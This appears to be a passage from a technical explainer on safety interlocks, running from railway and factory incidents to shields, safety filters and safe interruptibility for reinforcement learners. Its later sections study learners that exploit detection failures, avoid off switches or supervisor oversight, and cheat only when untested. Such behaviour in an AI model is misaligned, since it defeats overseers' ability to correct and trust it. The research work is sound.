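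A learner that can only send requests may still affect how often the proof's remaining assumptions fail. Suppose a track circuit on a little-used line sometimes misses a short train, and the ordinary timetable sends few short trains that way. A learner rewarded for moving trains quickly might try the line and find that the route behind a missed train releases early, which lets the next train through sooner. Training would then favour sending short trains there. The learner would make only requests that the proof allows, but detection failures, which the proof assumes do not happen, would become more frequent.

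## How do people get round interlocks?

Drivers and machine operators learn which actions an interlock stops, how much time and effort they lose when it does, and which workarounds succeed. Accident reports and factory surveys document three ways this learning weakens protection: a response to the interlock becomes a habit, somebody bypasses the interlock to save time, or somebody leaves a test or maintenance arrangement in place. People may also take more risks because they feel protected, but the evidence for this is mixed.

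### Cancelling by habit

In Britain, the Automatic Warning System (AWS) sounds a horn that train drivers must cancel as they approach a yellow or red signal. AWS is only a partial interlock, because a driver who presses the cancel button within about three seconds can carry on at full speed. McLeod, Walker and Mills, in *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, quote a railway writer's remark that nobody ever thought drivers would ignore the warning.

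On 4 March 1989, a fast train approaching Purley, in south London, passed two yellow signals that warned of a red one ahead. According to the Department of Transport's *Report on the Collision that occurred on 4th March 1989 at Purley* (1990), the signals, brakes and AWS were all working, and the inspector concluded that the driver must have cancelled the horn twice without heeding it. The driver braked when the red signal came into view, about 290 metres away, but from 80 mph such a train needed about 990 metres to stop. The train hit the back of another that had just crossed onto its line, and five passengers died.

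Trains had passed the same signal at red four times since 1984, once because of faulty brakes. Each time, the overlap beyond the signal had been long enough to prevent a collision. One of the drivers told the inquiry that cancelling the horn under a run of yellow signals became almost automatic.

His experience was common. McLeod and colleagues surveyed 277 drivers, and 155 of them (56%) had cancelled the horn automatically at least once, though most only a few times. On-train recorder data, from only one driver on one day, showed that in seven of eleven warnings the driver was already pressing the button before the horn sounded, probably after seeing the track magnet that triggers the horn.

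The horn also sounds for speed restrictions and some level crossings, and often the driver does not need to brake. The recorded driver accelerated after five of the eleven warnings, which McLeod and colleagues consider a mostly legitimate response. Pressing the button prevents an unwanted stop every time, but braking is only sometimes necessary, so a driver can easily come to press the button without considering whether to brake.

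Queensland's railway uses a similar system, and tried to make its alarm more noticeable by making it louder and the sound for green signals quieter. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Signal passed at danger involving passenger train TE43* (2025) describes a 2023 incident in Brisbane involving a train with these changes. The driver, who had about 25 years' experience, acknowledged 20 warnings on the way to one station, then acknowledged another for a red signal and could not remember doing so. The train stopped 64 metres past the signal.

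A sneezing fit had probably contributed, so habit may not have been the only cause. But the alarm still sounded the same for yellow and red signals, which is why the ATSB had expected the change in volume to make little difference. The ATSB supported introducing automatic train protection, which the Purley inspector had also recommended because a driver cannot cancel it and carry on.

### Bypassing to save time

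In factories, people often disable interlocks on purpose, which safety engineers call "defeating" them. For example, a worker can bridge the switch on a guard door with a piece of wire so that the machine runs with the door open.

German accident insurers began a two-year study of tampering with protective devices in 2003. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, used two questionnaires. One asked nearly a thousand safety experts for their general assessment, and Luken (2006) puts the number of replies at 940. Inspectors used the other to describe actual cases of tampering on about 200 machines. Since the second questionnaire covered known cases, it can help explain why people tamper but cannot show how often they do.

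The trade magazine Manufacturing AUTOMATION reports that 37% of protective devices are defeated. This is best read as the experts' estimate, not a count from inspections. Experts may overestimate the share if they mostly visit problem sites, or underestimate it if workers remove the evidence before a visit.

People also bypassed protective devices for reasons other than impatience. DGUV (2006), the German accident insurers' association, reports that some devices had to be bypassed before maintenance was possible. Other factors that Apfeld and colleagues examine include low productivity on machines with safety equipment, employers' tolerance of tampering, social pressure, and how easily a worker can defeat the device.

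A later German survey also suggests that management plays a part. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French organisation that follows workplace safety, reports that safety specialists estimated that people tamper with more than a quarter of all machines. The survey attributed about 10,000 injuries a year to tampering, and found that company management tolerated most of the tampering. DGUV recruited the 839 participants through trade fairs, seminars, magazines and social media, so they may not be typical. The result does not show that tampering has declined since 2006, because the earlier figure was a share of protective devices, not of machines.

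Tampering may also depend as much on the workplace as on the individual. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has seen it recur within the same organisations, according to the health and safety magazine SHP Online.

A stronger switch does not remove the reason to defeat a guard that gets in the way of the job. ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, therefore asks designers to look for that reason. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2007), an amendment published a year after the German survey, is subtitled "Design to minimize defeat possibilities", but the draft of the current edition (ISO, 2021) changed the subject of the relevant chapter to minimising "the motivation to defeat".

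Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a guide from a manufacturer of interlocks, presents the procedure as four steps:

1. Choose and install the interlock according to the standard's basic requirements.
2. Check each task on the machine for a remaining reason to defeat the interlock, such as faster work or a better view.
3. Remove or reduce that reason by changing the design or adding a suitable operating mode.
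4. If a reason remains, make the interlock physically harder to defeat, for example by mounting it out of reach or using a coded key that is difficult to imitate.

Suppose a lathe operator wires the door switch shut to watch the tool cutting. The designer could fit a window, or add a mode that runs the machine slowly with the door open. Apfeld and colleagues discuss a special mode for observing machine tools during production. Such a mode gives the operator a legitimate way to do the job, but it relaxes the protection, so it needs safeguards of its own.

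### Test and maintenance modes

Engineers sometimes have to disable or imitate part of a safety system to test or repair it. The railway or factory may then return to normal work without its full protection. AWS, for instance, has an isolation switch. Rail Engineer (2015) notes that a high-speed train was running with its AWS isolated when it was in a collision that killed seven people at Southall, west of London, in 1997.

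The collision at London Waterloo on 15 August 2017 began with a test arrangement inside the interlocking. Engineers rebuilding part of the station needed to test new signalling without operating all the track equipment. They connected a test desk, a panel of switches that sent the interlocking simulated readings from points and track circuits.

One set of points had three pairs of movable ends, A, B and C. The interlocking used one relay to register the position of A and B and another for C, and a signal could clear only when both relays showed the correct position. RAIB found that the two relays had originally shared a single circuit through all three ends. In June 2017, engineers gave C a separate circuit, but nobody updated the test desk, so it could no longer simulate C.

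A tester found the problem on 13 August and asked a colleague to fix it. The colleague's solution was to join the two circuits with four extra wires, which RAIB thought he probably fitted himself. This made the test desk work, but he did not record the wires because he expected somebody to remove them with the rest of the test equipment. He could have used registered test leads, which staff must count and remove before trains run again, but he wanted a solution that would last beyond his shift.

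The wires were still there when the line reopened. Early on 15 August, during another closure for testing, testers requested routes that moved A and B to the reverse position and then back towards normal. C was clamped in the normal position throughout. As A and B began to return, current from C's detector passed through the extra wires and also energised the relay for A and B. The interlocking registered them as already in position and cut the power to their motor, so they stopped about halfway, unlocked.

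At 05:40, the signaller set a route over these points and the signal turned green. The train left its platform, took the wrong path at the points and struck a stationary engineering train at 13 mph. Nobody was injured.

Two further protections were missing. The test plan required staff to clamp all three ends and disconnect their motors, but they had secured only C. The engineering train was standing on a track circuit that would normally have locked the points, but the test desk was simulating that circuit too, so the interlocking was applying a sound rule to false readings.

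RAIB found no evidence that undue pressure had led the tester at Waterloo to add the wires. In factory cases, by contrast, people bypass a guard to work faster, and RAIB's *Serious irregularity at Cardiff East Junction* (2017) pointed to the time pressure of a large project in an earlier lapse at Cardiff. At Waterloo, a competent-looking repair to the test equipment was enough to create a gap in the working interlocking.

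### Do people take more risks when they feel protected?

Risk compensation means responding to protection by behaving more dangerously. A driver with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely. If drivers compensated fully, better brakes would not reduce the number of accidents.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car safety rules had not reduced total road deaths, because drivers had responded by taking more risks and more pedestrians had died. In a Munich trial in the 1980s, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without, and observers saw riskier driving in the taxis that had them.

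Later evidence on driver assistance suggests that drivers don't cancel out all of its safety benefit by taking more risks. Klingegård cites research in which a combination of collision warning, brake support and adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set distance from the car ahead) reduced crashes into the car in front by 38%. Cars with lane-keeping assistance were 9% less likely to run off the road, but the system had no significant effect on head-on crashes. Careful drivers may be more likely to buy cars with these systems, which would exaggerate the benefit.

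It is plausible that people partly compensate for safety improvements, but the evidence does not support a general rule that they cancel out every one. The evidence also applies only indirectly to interlocks, because anti-lock brakes and lane-keeping assistance mostly help drivers do what they intend, while an interlock blocks some commands.

### Where the comparison with machine learners holds

Workers and learners both have an incentive to defeat an interlock that blocks harmless actions. Bypassing it saves a worker time and can earn a learner more reward.

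Suppose a learner drove the train and could cancel the AWS horn without penalty by pressing the button. Pressing it would avoid an unwanted stop, so training would favour pressing it at every warning. The learner would also need to experience the consequences of passing red signals before training could teach it to brake. Its behaviour might resemble a driver's habit, but the cause would differ. The driver at Purley knew what the warning meant and apparently had a lapse of concentration, whereas the learner might never have learned to connect the warning with danger.

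The comparison between people and learners fails for most physical tampering, because a learner that can only send commands to a machine cannot open a cabinet and bridge a switch as a worker can. People also know what a guard is for, which can help them plan a bypass without trial and error. But understanding the injury it prevents can also persuade them to leave an inconvenient guard alone. A learner has no comparable reason to do so if its reward does not count the hazard.

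For these reasons, the German percentages cannot be used to predict how often machine learners will get round their interlocks, but they are more relevant to the people who supervise the learners. An engineer whose robot keeps stopping for no good reason has much the same incentive to loosen the interlock as a factory manager has to tolerate a bypassed door switch.

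## How is an interlock for a learning agent built?

A moving machine's momentum keeps it going after the interlock blocks an action, so the interlock has to act while a safe response is still possible. Designers must therefore first work out which states allow a safe response.

### The safe set

Suppose a learner drives a train towards the buffer stop at the end of a platform line and chooses a new command every second. The brakes can slow the train by at most 1 m/s², so from a speed of v m/s it needs at least v²/2 metres to stop, which is 200 m at 20 m/s.

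The learner now proposes to accelerate at 0.5 m/s² for one second. The train would travel 20.25 m and reach 20.5 m/s, and would need another 210.1 m to stop. The interlock can allow the command only if at least about 230.4 m remain.

With 215 m left, a second of acceleration would not hit anything. But it would leave the train 194.75 m from the buffers, and even full braking from there would end in a collision at about 5.5 m/s. An interlock that looked for collisions only in the next second would allow the command. It has to check whether a safe response will still exist afterwards. For a train at 20 m/s that can accelerate, coast or brake fully, the check gives these results:

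| Distance left | Commands the interlock can allow |
|---|---|
| 230.4 m or more | Accelerate, coast, brake |
| 220 m to 230.4 m | Coast, brake |
| 200 m to 220 m | Brake |
| Less than 200 m | None that prevents a collision |

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on safety filters, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but it is already outside the safe set because it cannot stop in time. For the train, the safe set contains every state in which the remaining distance is at least v²/2. Full braking from any state in this set keeps the train inside it, so an interlock that never lets the train leave always has a safe command available. The set does the same job as the invariant in a proof of a railway interlocking.

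A smaller set with this property is also safe, but less permissive. Engineers often have to accept one because computing the largest safe set is impractical for complicated machines. The set also depends on the model. If wet rails reduce the braking to 0.8 m/s², the train needs 250 m to stop from 20 m/s, and an interlock that assumes dry rails can brake too late.

### Computing a shield as a game

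When the learner chooses from a limited list of actions, a program can compute which of them are safe. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues showed how in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). In one of their examples, the learner opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save energy. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

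The designers write these requirements in temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences of events. In the formulas below, G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", with one step per second:

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

The second line requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps. A matching rule covers opening.

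The designers also supply an abstract model of the tank. In the model, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The model leaves out the heater's energy use, which the learner has to discover for itself. Leaving out such details keeps the computation manageable.

A program then combines the rule and the model into a game. At each step the environment chooses any change in the water level that the model allows, and the shield's side chooses a valve setting. The environment wins if the rule is ever broken. The winning region, W, contains the states from which the shield's side can keep the rule from ever being broken, so it is the safe set.

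To find W, the program works backwards, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains. It first marks the states in which the rule is already broken. It then marks every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked state, whatever the agent does, and repeats this until it finds no more. The unmarked states form W. In a game state g with a new observation l, the allowed actions are those that lead to a state in W:

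Allowed(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

Here δ gives the next state of the game. The tank's game has 602 states, and the program computed its shield in less than a second.

The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The tank still has room for several litres at that point, but the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres while nothing flowed out. Near the bottom, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres if the valve closed for three seconds.

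Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield enforces the rule during and after training, whatever the learning algorithm. They also proved that it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then break the rule whatever the learner did. Both results assume that the real environment stays within the model. The game counts a departure from the model as a win for the shield, so the guarantee would no longer apply if a faulty pump delivered 3 litres per second.

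### Offering safe actions or correcting the chosen one

A pre-shield gives the learner a list of the allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the learner propose any action and replaces the proposal if it is unsafe. With the train 225 m from the buffers, a pre-shield would list only coasting and braking, while a post-shield would replace a proposal to accelerate with one of those two.

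A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that can accept a list of forbidden actions, and several common algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield works with any algorithm and with trained policies, but its designer has to decide how it chooses replacement actions. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest letting the learner rank several actions so that the shield can execute the highest-ranked safe one. Both types enforce the same rule, but they give the learner different experience to train on.

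A pre-shield alone does not quite meet the definition of an interlock, because it relies on the learner's software to choose from its list of safe commands. If a bug made the software ignore the list, an unsafe command could reach the machine. A final check on the command path would block that command.

### Three kinds of safety filter

Steering, thrust and braking can take any value within a range, so a program cannot list the allowed actions. Safety filters handle such controls in three main ways. In the formulas below, x is the current state, u_p is the proposed action and u is the executed action.

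A switching filter hands control to a backup controller when the proposed action would leave the safe set S. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) gives a version of this rule:

u = u_p if F(x, u_p) ∈ S, and u = b(x) otherwise

F predicts the state one time step ahead, and b(x) is the backup controller's command. In the train example, the backup is full braking. If the learner proposed accelerating at 225 m, the filter would apply full braking, although coasting would also have been safe.

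Hobbs and colleagues describe a switching filter that saved a pilot's life in May 2016. A student flying an F-16 passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. A filter that returns control as soon as the state is safe may switch rapidly back and forth, which wears out equipment and makes the ride rough.

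The system's designers also had to keep it from intervening too early. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Because pilots can turn it off, the system is not strictly an interlock, but a version for a learning agent could leave out the off switch.

A barrier filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the machine safe. It uses a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and solves this problem at each moment:

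choose u to minimise ‖u − u_p‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) + αh(x) ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the action u. The constant α sets how quickly the machine may approach the edge. Far from the edge, h can fall quickly, but at the edge it cannot fall at all.

For the train, h = d − v²/2, where d is the remaining distance. If α is 1 per second, the condition becomes u ≤ h/v − 1. At 215 m and 20 m/s, h is 15, so the filter replaces the proposed acceleration of 0.5 m/s² with braking at 0.25 m/s². At 200 m and the same speed, h is zero and the filter brakes fully.

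This calculation assumes that the filter updates continuously. At 230 m the filter would allow the full 0.5 m/s², but accelerating for a whole second requires 230.4 m. A barrier filter must therefore update much more often than once a second or keep an extra margin. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) write in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that the main difficulty is finding a suitable function h for a machine with limited controls. Keeping the distance to an obstacle positive isn't enough, because the machine, like the train, needs room to brake.

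A rollout filter avoids computing the whole safe set in advance. It simulates the proposed action for a short time Δt, followed by the backup controller for a time T_b. It accepts the action only if

x(t) ∈ C for all 0 ≤ t ≤ Δt + T_b, and x(Δt + T_b) ∈ S₀

C contains the states in which no rule is yet broken, and S₀ is a small set of states in which the machine can stay safely. To check the proposed acceleration, the filter would simulate one second of it and then 20.5 seconds of braking, and would accept the action if the train stopped before the buffers. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its S₀ might be a holding circle. The simulation checks only a finite number of moments, so it could miss a brief violation between two of them unless the designers add a margin.

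Rollout filters can be too cautious, because they judge the learner's action by whether the backup would work immediately afterwards. Kim and colleagues compared three filters in a simulated corridor. An obstacle repeatedly swept through the corridor faster than the robot could move, but the robot could shelter in a side pocket. Two of the filters, a standard rollout filter and a barrier filter based on the same backup, kept sending the robot back to the pocket, so it never reached its goal. The robot's ordinary controller was in charge 55.3% of the time with the rollout filter and 28.8% with the barrier filter.

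A third filter, called gatekeeper, searched for the longest time the robot could follow its ordinary controller before switching safely to the backup. With this filter, the ordinary controller ran 87.5% of the time, and the robot reached the goal. The results are averages over five trials.

However, Kim and colleagues used fixed controllers. Gatekeeper must predict the controller's actions over several seconds, and a learner may explore at random or change its policy in that time. The prediction would then be wrong, so gatekeeper would need to recheck every new action or freeze the policy for the whole predicted period. The standard rollout filter needs only the next action.

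With that exception, a filter's guarantee covers any controller, as the proof of an interlocking does, provided the machine behaves as modeled. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers therefore need not reverify the filter when the controller changes.

### Allowing a small risk

Some tasks become impossible if the interlock has to rule out every accident. A drone, for example, could never fly near other aircraft if its shield had to guard against anything they might do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore introduced shields that keep the learner safe with high probability.

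Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′, h − 1)

The sum covers every possible next state s′. P is the probability of reaching s′, h is the number of steps the rule covers, and p is the lowest achievable probability of an accident in the remaining steps. The shield allows the action if the action's risk is at most a threshold δ.

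Small risks can add up under this rule. Suppose the threshold is 10% over four steps, action B causes a crash 6% of the time, and action A never does. The shield allows B at every step, because choosing A afterward would keep the future risk at 6%. But a policy that chooses B all four times will crash in about 22% of runs. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar example to show that a policy can obey the shield at every step and still exceed the overall limit.

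Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem by giving the learner a risk budget. They add to each state a number q, the highest probability of an accident still permitted from there on. At the start, q equals the overall limit. When the learner chooses an action, it also divides the budget among the possible next states, subject to two conditions:

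Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′) ≤ q, and q(s′) ≥ β(s′)

The first condition prevents the learner from exceeding its risk budget. In the second, β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from s′, so the learner can't enter a state with too small a budget to continue. An unsafe state requires a budget of 1.

In the example, the learner starts with a budget of 0.10. If it chooses B and survives, the first condition becomes 0.06 × 1 + 0.94q′ ≤ 0.10, so its new budget, q′, can be at most about 0.043. Choosing B again would require 0.06, so the shield blocks it.

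Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall proved that any policy based on the current state and budget stays within the overall limit in training and in use. The best policy under the shield also comes close to the best safe policy if β is accurate. Their largest test, a version of Pac-Man, had more than 100,000 states even after they left out the coins.

The method requires knowing the probabilities that affect safety. The limit applies to each run separately, so with a limit of 1%, training for 10,000 runs could involve about 100 accidents. With a limit of zero, the method gives almost the same shield as the game described earlier.

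### When the model or the state is uncertain

Engineers rarely know the exact probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to models that give a set of possible probabilities for each event. It proves that the shield allows all the policies that are safe whichever of these probabilities are correct, and no others. If engineers estimate the sets from data, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, because the data may be unrepresentative. They also have to collect the data safely, for example by following a policy they already know to be safe.

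The current state may also be uncertain. If the train's sensors place it between 225 and 235 m from the buffers, a cautious interlock has to assume 225 m and block acceleration. Computing an exact shield for such cases is hard and sometimes impossible, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, but programs can compute a conservative one that keeps the safety guarantee and blocks some safe actions as well. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) handles noisy sensors by grading actions by their probability of being safe, instead of sorting them into safe and unsafe. Its method guarantees that training converges, but this guarantee doesn't limit accidents.

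Experiments can hide this problem by giving the shield better information than the learner has. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a learner to play the submarine game Seaquest from the screen alone, but their shield read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. An interlock on a real submarine would have to rely on gauges, which can fail.

If no model is available, a program can learn the shield from experience. *ProSh* (2025) describes a method that learns to estimate the risk of each action. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates, which is a weakness early in training. The theory covers only environments without chance events. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that updates the model, shield and policy together during training.

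A shield that keeps learning has no fixed rule, so it falls outside the strict definition of an interlock. The policy also influences the data the shield learns from. If the policy rarely visits a dangerous area, the shield may estimate the risk there poorly. Freezing the shield after training would give it a fixed rule, but it wouldn't correct such an error.

### Tools that build shields

Until recently, using a shield required expertise in formal methods and a lot of extra programming. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) released TempestPy, which connects an existing shield-building program to the Python software that most researchers use to train learners. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a threshold. The program then computes the risk of every action once, before training, and applies the results as a pre-shield or post-shield.

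The user still has to write the model and a short function that translates the learner's observations into the model's states. A mistake in that function would make the shield apply the rules for the wrong state. Pranger and Könighofer also built MiniGridSafe, a set of simple grid worlds with slippery floors and moving opponents. For these worlds, the software generates the model automatically and no translation is needed.

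In one of these worlds, the learner had to cross slippery tiles beside lava. Learners with shields set at thresholds of 1% and 0.1% had few accidents, while an unshielded learner kept having them throughout training. TempestPy applies its threshold to each action separately, so small risks can still add up. If no action meets the threshold, it allows the least risky one. The current version handles only small models, so a shield for a real robot would still take considerable work.

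### Railway principles and their counterparts

Shields divide the work as railway interlockings do, but they depend more heavily on working sensors and computers. A failed relay stops the trains, whereas the F-16 system does not intervene if it detects a fault in equipment it relies on, and the pilot loses its protection. It is designed this way because a faulty navigation sensor could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

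| Principle | On the railway | In a shield or safety filter | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and permission | The signaller requests a route, and the interlocking grants or refuses it | The learner proposes an action, and the interlock allows or replaces it | Closely, but a moving machine needs a safe replacement immediately |
| Locking | Points stay locked until the train has cleared them | A rule can hold a setting for a fixed time, or the backup can keep control until the danger has passed | Partly. A filter that checks each step afresh has no counterpart |
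| Conflicting routes | One train's route locks out another's | Shields for several learners can coordinate their actions | No counterpart in a shield for a single learner |
| Fail-safe state | Without power, signals turn red and trains stop | The backup takes the machine to a state where it can remain, such as a standstill or a holding circle | No general counterpart to failing safe without power, because the backup usually has to keep working |
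| Occupancy detection | A broken track circuit registers the track as occupied | Sensors report the state, and monitors look for missing or implausible readings | No standard counterpart. A failed sensor may report a safe state |
| Overlap | Clear track beyond the signal allows for late braking | A margin inside the safe set allows for errors and delays | Closely |

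## Which learning algorithms respond to being overridden?

A shield or safety filter gives the same guarantee whatever the learning algorithm, but the policy trained with it depends on the algorithm. Some algorithms learn as if overrides never happened, while others learn to propose different actions or seek out different states because of them.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because its designers want it to prioritize outdoor work. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for outdoor work is then about 0.5, so a robot that learns from this experience will stay indoors.

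### A model of overridden actions

Langlois and Everitt analysed such cases by adding one component to the Markov decision process. It is a selection function,

P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the learner's policy is π. Without an interlock, this is simply the probability π(a | s) that the policy proposes a. For an interlock that removes forbidden actions and rescales the rest, it is

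P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s) / Z if a is allowed, and 0 otherwise

where Z is the total probability that the policy gives to allowed actions. Langlois and Everitt call the result a modified-action Markov decision process.

The selection function can depend on the whole policy as well as the current proposal, so the model also covers a supervisor who tests the policy elsewhere, or who inspects a neural network's inner workings before letting it proceed. It can also represent physical damage, such as a worn motor that no longer carries out commands reliably.

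Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives that overrides can create. An algorithm has an adversarial state incentive if it favours policies that lead to states where overrides are less restrictive, for example by disabling an off switch or moving out of a supervisor's sight. The Road Runner agent that went to a corner where its classifier failed seems to fit this description. An algorithm has an adversarial policy incentive if it favours policies shaped to escape overrides in the current state. For example, a network might develop inner workings that look harmless to an inspector.

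The policy incentive also covers learning to cooperate with an interlock. If an interlock blocks acceleration near the buffers and the learner starts proposing to brake there, the learner has changed its policy to avoid an override, which is usually what the designers want. An algorithm with neither incentive will not learn to work around the interlock or to cooperate with it.

### Four ways to learn

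Langlois and Everitt compared four learning methods. Three of them keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after executing action a in state s. After each step they update one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γV − Q(s, a)]

Here a is the executed action, R is the reward, α is the learning rate and V is the estimated value of the next state, s′. The methods differ only in how they calculate V:

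| Method | V |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | The highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′ |
| Virtual Sarsa | Q(s′, a′) for an action a′ drawn afresh from the policy |
| Empirical Sarsa | Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ executed next |

In Q-learning, an override changes which entry the algorithm updates but not the value that the entry approaches. The reward and next state result from the executed action, and V is calculated as if the best action will follow, even if the interlock would block it. The estimates therefore converge to those for the task without overrides. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same estimates if its exploration fades, because its update uses the next action that the policy chooses, before any override.

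Empirical Sarsa learns from the action that was actually executed next, so overrides lower its estimates of the states where they reduce reward. These lower estimates then spread back to earlier states, so the algorithm accounts for future overrides. But it chooses its current action by picking the highest entry in the table, as though that action were certain to be executed. It therefore has the state incentive but not the policy incentive.

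The remaining method is direct reward maximisation. An evolution strategy, for example, tries slightly different policies and moves towards those with the highest total reward. It has both incentives, because it favours any behaviour that raises the total, including avoiding overrides.

Orseau and Armstrong give a small example in which Q-learning and ordinary Sarsa learn different behavior. In state 1, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the learner where it is, while action a gives 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, a gives 1 again, but an interruption can force b, which gives nothing. Each step of delay halves a reward's value. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and always choosing b is worth 1.8. If interruptions occur at least half the time in state 2, choosing a is worth at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75, even if every later step gives the full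 reward of 1. Sarsa learns to stay out of state 2, whereas Q-learning still prefers a.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if repeated interruptions during training don't stop it from learning a policy that would be optimal if it were never interrupted again. They proved that Q-learning has this property. Sarsa does not, but it gains the property if its updates use the next action its own policy would have chosen, even when an interruption forces a different one. They also proved a slightly weaker result for an idealised learner that eventually behaves optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, so even a very capable learner need not resist interruption.

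How an algorithm calculates V is a better guide to whether it ignores overrides than whether it is on-policy or off-policy. Leike and colleagues had explained the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa by the fact that Q-learning is off-policy and Sarsa is on-policy, but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that a learner generally gets less reward if it disregards how overrides work.

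### The supervisor's test

Langlois and Everitt tried all four methods on the choice between a real job and a simulation. The supervisor tests the policy in the simulation and aborts the real job if the policy cheats in the test. It never checks what the policy proposes in the real job.

The real job pays 2 for honest work and 3 for cheating, the simulation pays 0 and 1, and an abort costs 3. In 10% of episodes the learner enters the option it did not choose, so it gets experience of both. These numbers are enough to work out what each policy earns on average:

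| Method | Chooses | Proposes in the real job | Proposes in the simulation | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real job | Cheating | Cheating | 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Cheating | Cheating | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real job | Cheating | Honest work | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 |
| None (honest policy, for comparison) | Real job | Honest work | Honest work | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 |

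Each method learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning estimates the value of the real job as 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, which would be correct without a supervisor, but its policy actually earns −2.6. Empirical Sarsa's estimates do include the aborts, so it chooses the simulation. It still doesn't earn the 1.8 available for honest work, because within each job its table assigns cheating a higher value than honesty.

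The three table-based methods started with the honest policy only because of the order in which the program broke ties. They earned close to 2 per episode at first, and then training made them worse. The evolution strategy needed far more data, but it found the policy with the highest return, which passes the test in the simulation and cheats in the real job.

Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the most preferable of the four, even though they earn the least. Their constant failures show the supervisor that the reward is faulty, while the evolved policy hides the fault. This advantage lasts only as long as the supervision, because both policies would cheat in the real job once the tests stopped.

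### The button and the whisky

In the warehouse grid with the off switch, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not press the button, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy did. The result for virtual Sarsa is less certain than the others because individual runs switched back and forth between the two routes. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate they used to speed up training.

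These algorithms get the opposite verdict in a second grid from Leike and colleagues. The learner earns 50 for reaching the gold, and a flask of whisky on the direct path adds 5. After drinking it, the learner moves at random most of the time. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, walking around the flask returns 44 and drinking typically returns about 1. The random moves also override the learner's choices, but here the designers want the learner to take them into account.

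Langlois and Everitt used a smaller version of this grid, in which the random moves tended to lead away from the gold. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, because they estimate values as if the learner could still walk straight to the gold afterwards. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it. None of the four methods behaved as intended in both grids.

Leike and colleagues found the same split with neural networks. Rainbow drank the whisky with its usual Q-learning rule and avoided it with a Sarsa rule. In these tests, they had switched off multi-step returns, a standard Rainbow feature that adds up the rewards from several real steps before relying on an estimate. With three-step returns, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky even under the Q-learning rule, probably because the rewards from those steps depend on executed actions and so include the effect of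 any overrides. An engineer who turned this feature on to speed up learning could unintentionally make the learner respond to its interlock.

### Which action the data record

The discussion so far has assumed that the training data record the executed action. If they record the proposed action instead, the override becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning takes it into account.

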